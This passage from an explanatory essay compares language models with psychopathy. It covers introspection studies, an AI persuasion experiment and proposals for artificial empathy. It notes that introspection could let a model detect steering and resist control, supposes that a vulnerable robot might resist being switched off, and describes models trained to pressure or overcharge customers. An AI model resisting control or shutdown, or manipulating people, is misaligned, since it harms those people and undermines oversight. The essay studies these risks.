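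Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its accuracy about behaviour to 63.2%, and a small amount of extra training on a related question raised it to 69.7%. Giving the model examples with answers raised its accuracy about behaviour to 66.0% but lowered its accuracy to 14.0% on whether the behaviour was reasonable. Saxena and colleagues tested only three fairly small models, so their results don't show what the strongest systems can do.

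All these tests measure skill, so a model that correctly predicts that the shopper will buy the milk gets full marks whether it would then warn her or raise the price. The skill needed for a perfect score would make a model more useful or more dangerous to her, depending on what it was trying to do.

### What language models know about themselves

Graziano thinks language models lack stable models of themselves, but there is some evidence that they have limited self-knowledge. This is hard to test by asking models about themselves, because they have learned from vast amounts of text in which people describe their own thoughts. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model's apparent introspection is often an illusion for this reason.

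Researchers can get around the problem by changing a model's internal activity themselves. They find a pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept, such as the sea, add it while the model is processing something unrelated, and ask whether the model notices anything. Since the conversation doesn't mention the sea, a correct answer has to come from the model's internal state. In the version described in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the researchers tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its mind and ask whether it detects one. A response counts as a success only if the model says it noticed something before or while it names the concept, because the injected pattern might otherwise just make it talk about the sea.

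*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* concludes that current models have at least "a limited, functional form of introspective awareness". Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, did best. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found a similar ability in openly available models, although it was mostly hidden and depended heavily on how the researchers worded the question. At best, the models' responses carried 1.66 bits of information about which concept the researchers had injected, about enough to identify one of three equally likely concepts.

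This is self-knowledge, but not necessarily an attention schema, because a model could detect an injected concept without a general representation of its own attention. Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues (2026), in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, propose checking whether a model's reports about itself match its attention, which would come closer to testing Graziano's theory.

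Self-knowledge could help a model warn people when it is unsure, but it could also help the model resist control. *Latent Introspection* notes that researchers often propose steering models by altering their internal activity, for example to stop them noticing that they are in a test. A model that can detect such changes might be harder to steer.

### Persuasion with little need for mindreading

Persuading someone is closer to what an exploiter does than answering questions about a story is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people in nearly 19,000 written conversations. In most, the persuader tried to win someone over to a position on a British political issue. The researchers measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after each conversation, and compared the change with the effect of an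 unrelated chat.

| Human persuaders | Their effect in points | AI's lead over them in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues, had been paid to research them, and could win up to £1,000. Even after about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they remained 4.1 points behind.

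In another experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give some of it to the charity Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for talking to canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. Neither effect was detectable when people decided again about donating four or five months later. AI's effect on political attitudes shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

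The AI systems seem to have won mainly by writing more. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. An AI restricted to human length and speed did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since the share of false claims barely correlated with whether they thought their partner had lied (r = 0.05).

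People rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, but that doesn't necessarily mean it read them exceptionally well. The restricted version left people feeling less understood than the unrestricted one, which suggests that people can feel understood partly because someone writes them long, quick replies. A psychopathic swindler who relies on stock flattery similarly benefits when people mistake it for understanding. The experiments don't rule out that mindreading helped, but they give little reason to think the AI's lead depended on it.

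The results don't show what an AI would choose to persuade people of, either. The system asked for donations because the researchers had told it to, and the money went to a real charity. The same skill could raise money for a fake one, unless the system's training led it to refuse. Hackenburg and colleagues mentioned scams among the dangers but did not test whether the systems would take part in one.

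### Attempts to supply the missing concern

If understanding others doesn't bring concern for them, developers might try to build concern separately. In 2023, Christov-Moore and colleagues proposed giving machines vulnerability and affective empathy, an idea that USC Dornsife's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* presents to a wider audience. For example, a robot might need to keep its battery and temperature within safe limits, and an internal alarm would go off if it failed. Signs that a person was in trouble would set off the same alarm. This resembles Blair's account of how other people's distress restrains violence.

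A vulnerable robot could still protect its own battery and ignore a person on the floor, much as the psychopathic prisoners responded strongly only when they imagined being injured themselves. To make the robot cooperative, engineers would also have to link its response to harm to itself with its response to harm to others.

Even with that link, the robot could silence its alarm by looking away, as people do when they feel personal distress without concern. It might also resist being switched off, because it would have something to lose. And people could exploit it by pretending to be in trouble.

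In 2024, Carauleanu and colleagues proposed instead making a language model represent itself and others more alike. Their method, self-other overlap training, compares the model's internal activity when it processes something about itself with its activity when it processes something about another person or system, then trains the model to reduce the difference. They hope a model will be less likely to deceive someone it represents much as it represents itself.

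*Artificial Empathy* (2026) accepts that the method can produce behaviour that appears aligned with people's interests, but objects that the method rests mainly on intuition and works only if researchers have correctly identified which activity represents the self and which represents others. If they picked out something else, such as the difference between the words "I" and "you", the training might change how a model writes without changing its goals.

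Too much overlap could also make a model worse at mindreading, which requires keeping another person's mental state separate from one's own. Without this separation, a medical chatbot might mention a drug interaction without explaining the term to a patient who doesn't know it, or respond as if she wants the treatment it would recommend. Ideally, training would make a model treat her welfare as it treats its own aims without confusing her knowledge with its own. It is not obvious that reducing a single distance can achieve this without also causing that confusion.

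A machine can also be honest without caring about people. A household robot that had learned never to deceive anyone might tell a burglar where the silver is, which a robot that cared about the family would not do. Tests of self-other overlap should therefore include cases in which being honest with one person harms another.

*Artificial Empathy* proposes an alternative based on the theory that people understand others by putting themselves in their place. Its framework is meant to detect other agents and reconstruct how they make decisions. Despite the name, this is closer to mindreading than affective empathy, and a machine could use it to help those agents or to outmanoeuvre them.

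### Where the comparison with psychopathy fails

Calling a language model a sociopath suggests that it lacks something most people have. It may, but it probably lacks much more than a psychopathic person does. Graziano thinks that current models almost certainly have no genuine emotions, because they have no autonomic nervous system, which controls sweating and heartbeat. PRISM links his view to William James's theory that emotions are perceptions of changes in one's own body.

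Blair's skin-conductance experiment measured a response of this same system, and the psychopathic men differed from other prisoners mainly in their response to distress. If Graziano is right, a language model feels nothing when a user is upset or when it is about to be switched off. This is a problem for his proposal, because a machine that attributed awareness to people but felt no emotion would understand that they were suffering without being moved by it, which is how Blair describes psychopathic people.

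A model without feelings would not necessarily exploit anyone. A psychopathic swindler wants money, comfort or status, as most people do, and cares little about what his victims lose. Someone who wanted nothing would have no reason to cheat a widow, however little he cared about her. A language model's aims, so far as it has any, come from its training and instructions. Training that rewards sales may teach it to pressure lonely customers without any selfishness in the human sense, while training that rewards protecting customers may lead it to treat them well without feeling anything for them. Graziano would call such good treatment mere compliance, which might fail in situations unlike those in training.

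A person's psychopathic traits also persist from day to day, while the same language model can write as a devoted nurse in one conversation and as a swindler in another. Its answers to an empathy questionnaire would be even less informative than a prisoner's, because they could depend on which character it had been asked to play.

But because a model's aims come from training, researchers could also run a cleaner experiment on models than on people. They could train copies of one model to advise customers, rewarding some for the seller's profit and others for the customer's savings, and give half of each group an attention schema. If a schema makes a model more concerned for customers, the profit-trained copies with one should overcharge less than those without. If it only improves prediction, they should overcharge more.
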